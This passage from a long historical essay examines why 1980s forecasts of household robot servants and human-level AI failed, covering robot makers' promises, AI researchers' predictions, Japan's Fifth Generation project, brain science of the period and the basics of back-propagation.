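In October 1988, Engelberger promised a robot household servant for 1991. He had written in a 1985 book that robot technology could produce one before the end of the 1980s. He thought that the robots of the mid-1980s had failed because they were expensive novelties. "Everyone went broke," he told the Los Angeles Times. His new company, Transitions Research, was testing a robot that carried meal trays around a hospital in Danbury, Connecticut. He planned to build on it to make "Homebot", a two-armed machine that would cook, clean, cut the grass and repair the refrigerator. It would cost about $50,000 and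 need a specially equipped house. Engelberger expected buyers to choose between a robot and a second Mercedes in 1991, and between a robot and a Volkswagen in 1997, but no such robot was on sale in either year.

The Los Angeles Times' *A Day in the Life*, published in its Sunday magazine that April, imagines the Morrows, a family living with their robots in the Granada Hills district of Los Angeles in 2013, in a house that switches itself on at six in the morning. A separate article, the Los Angeles Times' *The Ultimate Appliance* (1988), described the engineering behind the story. In it, Behnam Bavarian, who ran a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that household robots might start to reach the market by the late 1990s and would be "a reality in 25 years". They would wash dishes, cook, clean and hold a conversation. To have the robot cook pasta, an owner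 would buy the program on a floppy disc and load it.

Bavarian was counting on artificial neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on the brain, to let robots learn from their mistakes as a small child does. His robots would cost between $300 and $1,000, while Engelberger's would cost $50,000. The two specialists spoke to the same newspaper in the same year, yet their prices differed by a factor of at least 50. An expensive servant and a cheap appliance would have had very different markets, so forecasters agreed much less about the future than the phrase "a robot in every home" suggests.

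Jerry Lockenour, an engineer at the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, kept his copy of the magazine for 25 years to see how its predictions would turn out. When the forecast date came, the Los Angeles Times' *Talk Back* (2013) acknowledged that there were no housekeeper robots to cook or wash clothes. By then people could buy a robot that vacuumed on a schedule and returned to its charger by itself, which was one item on Bavarian's list.

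### A useful job at the right price

Most people in the trade came to roughly the same conclusion as Engelberger, that the robots did no useful job worth their price. Visitors to the 1984 congress in Albuquerque had kept asking, "What does it do?" Fowler thinks Bushnell bet wrong when he put fun ahead of usefulness. Ohno also considers whether Androbot's broken products and missed deadlines hurt the whole field's reputation. This may have reduced other companies' sales somewhat, but it can't explain why people who had heard exactly what the Gemini could do still didn't want it.

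A robot that did the housework would probably have found buyers even at a high price. Engelberger had asked people what they would pay for a round-the-clock servant built into a new house. Company presidents said $42,000 on average, and retired couples said $47,000. People often say they would pay more than they actually do, and Engelberger had a robot to sell, but these figures are several times the price of a Gemini. When someone did build a robot for a real household task, cost was the obstacle. The Los Angeles Times' *Robots Ready to Be on Call for Disabled* described a test of an automated kitchen in the home of two elderly people, one bedridden and the other using a wheelchair. The system cost about $50,000, more than the people who most needed it could pay.

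The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is the best evidence for this explanation. Colin Angle, a co-founder of the company that became iRobot, was working on interactive toys when he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Seeking Wider Acceptance of Robots, Designers Create Toys* (1998) that there was a market for a robot that could vacuum up his potato chip crumbs. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 for about $200. It was a disc with no arm, face or voice, and it did one chore. Its navigation was cruder than the Gemini's, since no Roomba kept a map of the home until 2015, but it sold in the millions. If a Roomba counts as a personal robot, the world reached something like Cabet's total about twenty years late, though few people in 1984 would have called a Roomba a robot servant.

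Roomba buyers were satisfied with a machine that did only one chore they disliked and cost about as much as an ordinary appliance. That also counts against Fowler's claim to Ohno that no robot will ever be enough until it can do anything a human can. Baer, who in the mid-1980s thought a vacuuming robot "not too farfetched" for the 1990s, was off by only a few years.

People didn't buy the robots because they did no useful work, and the makers knew this but couldn't build ones that did. RB Robot tried to turn the RB5X into a vacuum cleaner and could not make it practical. Popular Science's *An electric cow, a robot mailman, and other automatons we overestimated* quotes an inventor who admitted in 1983 that robots could not yet do anything that took "a great deal of mechanical or cognitive ability". That ruled out nearly all housework, so the makers fell back on entertainment and teaching.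 Bushnell may have preferred fun robots to useful ones, but his company also didn't know how to make useful ones.

A low price alone would not have made the robots of the 1980s successful. The kit version of Hero Jr. sold for $599.99, well below the $1,000 that Cabet expected a basic robot to cost by 1987, but it did not bring robots into millions of homes. A robot that drops one plate in fifty is worse than no robot. Vacuuming suited a cheap robot because the machine only has to cover the floor, and if it misses a patch one day, it will probably get it the next.

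### Home robots from 1990 to 2020

Predictions of a household robot servant continued after the first companies had closed. In the Los Angeles Times (1994), Jeffrey Burnstein, who had worked for a service-robot trade association in the 1980s, said homes were hard for robots because they had stairs, glass and visitors, and were often unpredictable. He still thought a machine that could keep old people out of nursing homes would be hugely valuable.

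In the early 2000s the optimism came mainly from large Asian companies. Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, could climb stairs and walk backwards, and Honda expected later versions to help in the house. Karl Ulrich, a professor of operations management, was doubtful, Knowledge at Wharton reported. He advised companies entering a new market to start with what customers need done, not how the machine does it. Honda built about 100 Asimos and never sold one to a household. The New Atlantis recounted that an executive at Bandai, the maker of the Tamagotchi, hoped its home robot would be able to help elderly people change light bulbs by the end of the decade. Such hopes were common enough that The Register's *A robot in every home by 2010* (2004), published on April Fool's Day, made fun of yearly predictions that Samsung would soon invent a servant to wash up, mow the lawn and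 clean the car.

In the late 2010s several well-funded companies tried Bushnell's approach again. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, and Kuri, a small robot on wheels, both failed in 2018, and the toy-robot company Anki closed in 2019. Some observers blamed the high prices of Jibo and Kuri, but Anki charged only about $250 for its robots and had raised more than $180 million from investors. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest article by a researcher whose own social-robot company had lasted two years, rejects the usual explanations, including the lack of any real need for such robots. The researcher compares the three products to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple introduced in 1993 and dropped in 1998. The Newton sold poorly, but designers learned from it, and within a few years similar devices from a rival, Palm, were selling very well.

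The article has evidence that people cared about these robots. One owner choked up on a podcast while describing how Jibo had said goodbye. But the robots' tricks got old quickly, and they could handle only one exchange at a time, so a Jibo could not follow a question like "Remember when I asked you about Florida yesterday?" Language models have since removed much of that limit for companions on a screen. This supports the researcher's view that people had some use for a companion, but it does not show that they will pay extra for one with a body.

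In *Social Home Robots*, Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the same magazine, compared the robots of 2018 with those of the early 1980s. Ackerman pointed out that phones and smart speakers had taken over some of the jobs that the old robots advertised, such as turning on the lights and looking things up. The new robots were still expensive, their purpose was still unclear, and they no longer had arms. Almost every home robot of the 1980s had arms of some kind, and the commercials showed them carrying things and even pouring drinks. Apart from BOB, which never went on sale, they could do this only if somebody first put the object in the gripper or on the tray. By 2018, most companies had stopped trying to make home robots that could handle objects.

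## What AI researchers expected

Most forecasts of household robots came from people who sold robots, advised the sellers or wrote for magazines. If AI researchers expected the same machines by the same dates, their error is a reason to trust experts' timelines less today. Otherwise, the failed forecasts mostly reflect marketing and journalism.

In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of AI made forecasts at least as bold as those in robot makers' brochures. By the 1980s, most of the researchers who left a record of their views had become cautious. Researchers in both periods said very little about robots in the home.

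Luke Muehlhauser (2016) made the fullest study of the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust AI timelines. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, then looked up the original texts of many famous predictions and often found that later writers had misreported them. He dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973.

### The founders' forecasts

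Artificial intelligence got its name from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, working out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They said they expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, but they did not promise to build AI in a summer.

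That was still far too hopeful, but Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, argue that it was a reasonable belief in 1955. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had a strong reason to suspect that understanding a page of English would be much harder. One warning sign was that the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thinking.

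Herbert Simon, another pioneer of AI, went further in a 1957 talk. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

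Chess mattered to these researchers because many of them believed that explaining great chess playing would also explain human thought. Feigenbaum and McCorduck later remarked that somebody should have paid attention to all the brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, gave the most explicit dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. He thought such a machine could design a better one, and that after the resulting "explosion" nobody would need to work. In 1962 he expected this in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

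Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Simon, Good and Minsky were not thinking about the home when they made their forecasts, but an artificially intelligent machine could presumably have kept somebody company, so they were in effect forecasting the talking companion too.

### Two misleading quotations

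In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. People who write about early AI often quote this prediction. Taken alone, it looks like a forecast of robots for every job by 1980, including housework.

Muehlhauser quoted the sentence in its original paragraph, where Simon uses the economic idea of comparative advantage to discuss how people and machines will divide work. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still leave him the typing, because she earns more in court. Similarly, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, even if machines could do every job. These included work that needs flexible handling of relatively rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that require face-to-face contact between people.

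Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. This seems too generous, because Simon said plainly, and wrongly, that machines would be technologically able to do any work people did. Comparative advantage would still leave people some work even if machines were better at everything. But Simon's paragraph as a whole is poor evidence that experts expected a robot maid by 1980. He thought people would go on doing work that required flexible handling in rough surroundings, and clearing a table or bathing an old man is that kind of work.

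The other famous quotation may be invented. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, an experimental wheeled robot, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought fifteen years was more likely.

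Minsky denied having said it, and McCorduck reports that he wrote a long rebuttal. She also quotes Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, as saying that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Raphael added that Darrach had described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the team never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky and Raphael had reputations to protect, but Darrach made careless errors that anyone can check. He spelled the robot's name "Shaky", called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get along a straight corridor.

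In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. This account has a weakness too, because the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying this is from 1981, and people often remember their old forecasts as wiser than they were.

Minsky's 1967 forecast, which he wrote himself, is enough to show that he was an optimist. Darrach's version in *Life* makes that mistaken forecast look ridiculous by putting the deadline in 1978, eight years after 1970, rather than in the 1990s, a generation after 1967.

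### Second thoughts in the 1970s

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers believed is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Muehlhauser gives the results. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

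So about a quarter of them agreed with Minsky, and considerably more expected to wait until after 2022. The survey's organisers don't seem to have asked people how confident they were, so someone who ticked "within 20 years" may have thought it only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, so as far as he could find, nobody polled AI researchers about human-level AI in the 1980s.

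In a Delphi study from the same period, AI experts estimated when various products of their research might appear. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which reported on the study, described machine intelligence as "still remote" from human thought in complexity.

Governments were losing patience at about this time. The US defence research agency DARPA reduced its spending on AI, and after a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973 the British government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. Researchers were also finding the work harder than they had expected. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a new student in 1974 and found it growing so fast that general intelligence seemed close. By the time he joined the laboratory a few years later, researchers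 had found that methods that worked in simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems.

In May 1978 some of the best-known people in AI met at Stanford to discuss its future, and the chairman asked them what progress was likely by 1990. Freksa reports in *The Future of AI and its Impact on Society* that they all considered AI an infant field, and nobody in that account promised a thinking machine by 1990. McCarthy pointed out that it had taken about 90 years to get from Mendel's laws of heredity to Watson and Crick's discovery, even with clever people working on the problem. Nils Nilsson expected "knowledge engineering", the craft of building expert systems, to emerge within ten years. Feigenbaum expected a "defense biggie", perhaps an information retrieval system, that would bring in enough money to keep research going.

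At a second panel, in Berkeley two weeks later, Milton Waxman of Hughes Aircraft suggested that the field develop an affordable "friendly household robot". He said it wouldn't put anybody out of work because nobody wanted to clean houses. He was recommending a project, and Freksa gives no date for it.

A 1978 article reported McCarthy as saying that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". He had used the same range for AI in general a year earlier, when he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and needed the Einsteins first. He gave a range so wide that it could hardly turn out wrong because he couldn't be more precise. If progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, more money and engineers won't make it possible to predict the date. He seems to have learned this from experience. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec,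 McCarthy had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

Robot engineers were more willing to give dates, but their dates were for factory robots. In July 1977, 31 researchers, manufacturers and users of industrial robots, including Engelberger, met in Virginia and took part in a Delphi forecast. *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop* (Evans, Albus and Barbera, 1978) reports that the group expected every kind of robot sense, including complex vision, to be on sale before 1985, and the market for industrial robots to be about $200 million in that year. The specialists in assembly work agreed that nobody yet sold a robot suitable for their job. The forecast covered only industrial robots, and Engelberger's promises of a household servant came later and were his own.

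### What the boom of the 1980s was about

AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s because companies could make money from it. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1 to work out which parts a customer's order required, and by 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Between 1980 and 1988 the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

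Muehlhauser thinks this excitement was mainly about useful programs for narrow jobs, not human-level AI, though he calls the evidence mixed. His strongest evidence is a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI or something close to it, only three of which date from between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two of these, and David Waltz, an AI scientist, made the other. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when it would match their estimates of the brain's computing power, a method that did not rely on expert systems.

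The business press gives less clear evidence of what researchers expected. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with a comparison of "genuine intelligence" in a computer to the Industrial Revolution, and with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. The rest described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It quoted Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, who worried that a fad would raise romantic hopes and end in great disappointment, as had happened before. Muehlhauser guesses, probably correctly, that the opening was only a hook, but someone who read only the first paragraph would have come away with the opposite impression from someone who finished the article.

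Most readers learned about AI from writers like Steven K. Roberts rather than from research journals. Roberts, a journalist who went to AI conferences between 1980 and 1983, thought the field had a public relations problem. News stories were too enthusiastic, while researchers wrote papers that no outsider could follow. He tried to do better in his February 1984 cover story, *Artificial Intelligence*, and much of it is careful. It explains that a computer lacks the shared background that lets two friends understand each other, and that nobody had yet built a store of common sense to replace it. But Roberts (1984) also expected that people would "soon" be able to speak of machines thinking without being contradicted.

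### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project is the strongest evidence that some researchers in the 1980s expected talking, reasoning machines within about ten years. The government announced it in October 1981 and planned to spend about $450 million over the decade, with industry matching or doubling that amount. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine extract from their book, described the project's goal as computers for the 1990s that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions.

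They called the reasoning machine a "singularity", an unprecedented event that would make ordinary prediction useless, and wondered what would happen when everyone had access to intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence". They thought Japan might have a clear advantage over the rest of the world by the mid-1990s. Yet they described existing machines as reasoning only "in some limited sense", and compared the state of AI to that of the motor car in 1890.

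Feigenbaum made more modest claims on television in late 1983. According to *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24*, a blog post about the show, he talked mostly about expert systems, such as one at the University of Pittsburgh that covered about 500 diseases. He also demonstrated one that helped a French oil company decide where to drill. He probably believed both the modest claims and the grand ones. But the book was also meant to persuade Americans to pay for a programme of their own, and the same post cites a later New York Times report that American computer scientists had exaggerated the Japanese threat to get more money from Washington.

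Even some of the people working on the project had doubts. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which ran it, opened in Tokyo in April 1982 with forty researchers, nearly all borrowed from companies and national laboratories. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted that they be under 35. When the hardware team showed him a two-year plan they already considered reckless, he told them to do it in a year and a half. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention a minority from firms that had sent staff only under government pressure and expected the project to embarrass Japan.

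McCarthy's judgment has held up better than the book he was reviewing. Writing for the magazine Reason (1983), he had little doubt that the project could build computers with many processors that ran programs written in formal logic, which he considered straightforward engineering. But the project also needed to give computers common sense, and he thought this required scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense and was told that no one was.

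This is roughly what happened. By 1987 Fuchi was presenting the project as a source of basic technologies for future systems, in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*. Two years later ICOT took a machine the size of two refrigerators to a laboratory near Chicago. The Los Angeles Times reported in *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) that the machine did not talk. Fuchi told reporters that the main goal was now parallel processing, in which many processors share a problem, rather than understanding language. The largest machine built by then had 64 processors, while the original plan had called for 1,000.

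The project ended in 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. A New York Times report, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described it as fizzling out with many of its goals unmet and its software free to anyone who wanted it. Feigenbaum told the newspaper that "no one is using the technology". Fuchi said that critics who had once called the project reckless now complained that it had not achieved its grand goals.

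Some computer scientists had a higher opinion of the Fifth Generation project. An American host of the 1989 demonstration considered the work "pretty much on track", and the New York Times credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. In his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Philip Treleaven most admired the original plan, for the way it had brought experts together and built a consensus. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* defines the purpose as using logic programming to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing, and the engineers achieved much of that. But this aim was narrower than the one announced in 1981. The project may have been worth its cost as research, but its forecast of machines that could hold a conversation did not come true.

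### The fear of an "AI winter"

In 1984, near the height of the boom, the main American AI conference held a panel on whether it would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". Within five years, the American military's self-driving vehicles would not work, the Fifth Generation project would fail, and every start-up would go bankrupt. Nobody would fund anything called AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott did not think this scenario, or even a milder version, was very likely.

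The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), supports Muehlhauser's view that senior researchers were trying to lower expectations. Roger Schank, also of Yale, said that the field was "nowhere near the solution". A colleague had once warned him that he was promising too much, and he had answered that he thought ten years was enough to do the things he had promised. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now doubted that he could do them in fifty.

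Schank also remembered that when he started in the field twenty years earlier, people who heard about his work would ask, "You mean computers can't do that already?" He thought people would always believe that computers already could, whatever the newspapers printed. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for the magazine Science, had just been to a seminar where most of the lay people did not distinguish AI from computers in general. If that was typical, much of the public was not following expert opinion on AI at all, and researchers' caution was unlikely to correct the popular forecast.

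But the transcript also contains evidence against Muehlhauser. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said that only five years earlier, people in the field had been announcing that they would "clone the human mind". That would have been around 1979, when by Muehlhauser's account researchers had already become cautious about such claims. Chandrasekaran named nobody and may have been exaggerating. Still, his remark suggests that some researchers talked more boldly among themselves than in print.

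The panel also disagreed about who was overexcited, though neither John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University nor Schank suggested that human-level AI was close. McDermott found that customers usually expected less of AI than he did, and he often had to describe a bigger role for a system than they had imagined. Schank worried about large companies, which were giving AI work to people who had done little more than read a book about it. He feared these companies would blame the whole field when the work went wrong.

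### Researchers who gave no date

Nearly everything known about early expectations comes from people who were willing to name a year, and optimists had more reason to do so. Most early AI papers include no prediction of how fast the field would move. When Shannon, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, was asked to look ahead in 1963, he wrote that the problem of machines becoming cleverer than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. This was a clear opinion from one of the most respected scientists in the field, but it can't be plotted on a graph of AI forecasts because it has no date.

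At a 1961 discussion, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said he was no expert on computers and was sceptical about AI. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky then bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person and would eventually manage handwriting. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a much longer attack on the field's methods in 1965. Counting only dated predictions would include Minsky and Good but leave out Shannon and Pierce, making the experts of the 1960s seem more united than they were.

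The scarcity of dates after 1971 is harder to interpret. Researchers may have stopped making predictions because they had come to think that human-level AI was far away, but they may also have been embarrassed. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of "crackpottery", and a scientist who worried about that had good reason not to publish a hopeful date. The collection is also missing some forecasts. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, compiled it from what they could find, and Muehlhauser came across several more in his own reading. Three published dates in two decades show that researchers were not arguing publicly that human-level AI would arrive by 1990 or 2000, but they are much weaker evidence of what those researchers privately believed.

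There is even less evidence about household robots. RAND's panel gave a median date of 1988, but it did so in 1964, in answer to a question that also covered sewer inspection. Among the specialists who spoke about home robots in the 1980s, Engelberger had one to sell and Bavarian was describing the kind of work his own laboratory did. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" is the only estimate from a leading AI researcher of the period, and a reporter relayed it to the public.

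## The view that too little was known about the brain

McCarthy thought that AI needed ideas nobody had had yet. One explanation of the failed forecasts is that those ideas had to come from understanding the brain. Only the human brain could hold a conversation, recognise a friend and clear a table, and in the 1980s nobody knew how it did so. On this view, anyone who promised a machine with the same abilities was guessing.

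The first AI researchers wondered how a machine could think like a human if nobody knew how humans think, according to Newquist's 1994 history of the field, which Muehlhauser quotes. Most of them expected to solve that problem within a few years.

### Shannon's argument

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a careful version of this argument in 1961, at the same discussion where Minsky offered Pierce his bets. A friend had charted computer scientists from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought they were already close to thinking, and had put Shannon slightly on the believers' side.

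Shannon started from Alan Turing's idea of a universal machine. With enough memory, a computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer can in principle imitate the brain. But he added that the imitation usually runs much more slowly than the original, and that somebody has to describe the original exactly. Nobody could describe the brain that way, because "we do not know the circuitry in detail," he said, or even how the individual components work.

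His wording allowed for another route, since a programmer who cannot describe the brain may still be able to describe the job. A payroll clerk can write down every rule for calculating wages, so a computer can calculate them without anyone knowing how the clerk's brain works. Expert systems later worked for much the same reason, in fields where a specialist could state the rules. Neither route was open for small talk, because although nearly everyone can do it, nobody could write down how or find out by looking at the brain.

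Shannon also suspected that existing computers were the wrong kind of machine for recognising patterns or translating languages. They performed one small operation at a time, and a single wrong connection would usually cause errors, whereas the brain did many things at once and kept working even with many faulty parts. He imagined a computer in which only groups of components, not individual ones, had identifiable functions. He said such a machine might be "very difficult for humans to invent", but he thought the hardware would probably be ready if somebody solved the theoretical problem.

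In 1963 he added that simulated networks of nerve cells had a few thousand cells at most, while he put the brain's total at about ten billion (the modern figure is 86 billion). He wrote that even with ten billion parts, nobody would know how to connect them. He expected no spectacular results from this research for a decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of nerve cells.

### What neuroscientists knew in the 1980s

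By around 1990, neuroscientists understood the nerve impulse very well. Channels in the cell's membrane open and let in sodium, which changes the voltage and opens the next channels, so a pulse travels down the fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. National Academies Press' *Neural Networks*, an account of a scientific symposium from that time, quotes the biophysicist Paul Adams calling this explanation the best-founded theory in neurobiology. Adams considered the other electrical activity in nerve cells more complex and less well understood. A neuron was clearly more than an on-off switch, because its response to the same inputs could vary with its recent history and the chemicals around it.

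Researchers also knew what some individual cells responded to. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and later monkeys, while showing the animals simple shapes. Many cells fired at a bar or edge tilted at one particular angle and stopped firing when it was turned. Cells they called "simple" needed the bar to be in an exact position, while "complex" cells tolerated some movement. They proposed that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple ones. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1981. But nobody could trace the steps from detecting a slanting edge to recognising an object such as a teacup.

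David Marr, a mathematician and physiologist at MIT, thought that recording from more cells would never be enough to explain the brain. In his book *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, he argued that scientists had to explain any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. A cash register and a person with a pencil follow the same rules of addition but use different procedures and parts. Marr proposed that an early step in seeing is to blur the image slightly and mark the places where brightness changes most sharply. This proposal was exact enough to program, but his account of how people recognise whole objects was much sketchier.

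Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, spent much of April 1979 in California discussing these questions with Marr and the physicist Tomaso Poggio. *Francis Crick's Legacy for Neuroscience* (Siegel and Callaway, 2004) traces part of the last chapter of *Vision* to those talks. In September, Crick published the essay "Thinking about the Brain", which Scientific American (1979) summarised as a call for new techniques and new ways of thinking. He asked for a way to stain every connection to a single neuron, a way to switch off all the neurons of one type while leaving the rest alone, and a way to stain each area of the cortex differently so that researchers could count the areas and see how they were connected. According to Siegel and Callaway, no anatomist knew how many neurons fed into a particular cell.

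Better methods alone would not have been enough. Brewminate quotes Crick's complaint that the field also lacked "a broad framework of ideas" for interpreting its results, just as genetics had lacked one before molecular biology. By the mid-1980s he saw that nobody was filling the gaps. In 1988 he admitted that he had not yet produced a theory that was both new and convincing.

### The worm with 302 neurons

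The best-mapped nervous system of the 1980s was that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) contains a nearly complete wiring diagram, now called a connectome. It covers 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles.

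White and his colleagues cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced each nerve fibre from picture to picture by labelling about 8,000 prints. The resulting map combined parts of several animals, including a male. Emmons (2015) explains in *The beginning of connectomics* that White had first built a system to do the tracing on a room-sized computer, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were not enough. Eileen Southgate, a technician, did much of the work by hand with coloured pens. The project took 15 years, an average of about 330 chemical synapses mapped per year.

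The map helped explain some of the worm's behaviour. Cells in the head that looked like touch sensors connected to the circuit for crawling backwards, and similar cells in the tail connected to the circuit for crawling forwards, which suggested why a worm moves away from whatever touches it. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston tested the idea by killing the suspected touch cells with a laser, and the worms stopped reacting to a gentle stroke from an eyebrow hair. Emmons writes that other behaviours were much harder to connect to particular circuits.

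White and colleagues had warned about this. Some chemical signals seemed to act at a distance, so they left no visible junction in the pictures, and neighbouring fibres might influence each other electrically. The worm was too small for anyone to record from its neurons with the methods of the time. In the same article, they wrote that "little is currently known" about how networks of neurons are connected in detail. If scientists could not fully explain a worm with 302 neurons, Ichiro Kato had no good basis for saying that his robot had the mentality of an eighteen-month-old child.

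People in the 1980s knew very little about how the brain produces conversation or skilled movement. Whether this explains the failed forecasts depends on what the builders and forecasters needed to know. They may have needed a design to copy, a few general principles, or only enough understanding to judge how much work was left.

### Whether builders had to copy the brain

Language models are strong evidence that a machine can hold a conversation without copying the brain. Their designers did not work from a map of the brain's language areas, and no neuron-by-neuron map of those areas existed in the early 2020s. By 2022 people were chatting on Character.AI, while scientists were still working on a wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

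Language models copy the brain in a way, because they learn from text that people wrote. But they copy what brains produce rather than how brains work, and engineers did not need neuroscience to collect text. Different parts and procedures can do the same sum, as in Marr's example of the cash register, so perhaps they can also hold the same conversation.

A better objection is that language models learn inefficiently. They train on far more text than a person could hear or read in a lifetime, so a closer copy of the brain might learn from much less. This is a good reason to study the brain, but it doesn't mean that the talking companions people expected in the 1980s require a copy of it. iRobot also didn't need to know how the brain controls movement to sell a robot vacuum cleaner. Robots that wash dishes or bathe people may require such knowledge, and the success of language models and robot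 vacuums is poor evidence that they don't.

### What neural networks took from neuroscience

The claim that builders needed some principles from the brain is more plausible, because language models are artificial neural networks, an idea that came partly from biology. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described simplified neurons that fire when their combined input reaches a threshold. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that the connection between two cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network that learned by changing the strengths of its connections.

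Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician, later described neural networks and programmed AI as two sisters in a fairy tale. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, the "natural" sister builds models out of "mathematically purified neurones", while the "artificial" one uses computer programs. Papert was partly making fun of the story, since it cast him as one of its villains. In a 1969 book, he and Minsky had proved that simple versions of these networks could not do certain tasks. Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook that blames the book for the near disappearance of neural network funding.

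Interest returned in the 1980s, helped by a method for training networks with several layers. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) called the method back-propagation and described the networks as made of "neurone-like units". Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by a weight, which represents the strength of the connection, and adds up the results. The total input to unit *j* is x_j = Σ y_i w_ji, where y_i is the output of unit *i* and w_ji is the weight of its connection to unit *j*. Unit *j* turns this total into an output between 0 and 1, y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−x_j)), and passes it on to the next layer.

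At first the weights are random, so the answers are wrong. The programmer measures the error as E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is what each output unit produced, d is what it should have produced, and the sum covers every output unit and every training example. The program then works backwards from the last layer, using calculus to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. It changes each weight by Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, a small step in the direction that reduces the error, where ε sets the step's size. The program repeats these steps many times.

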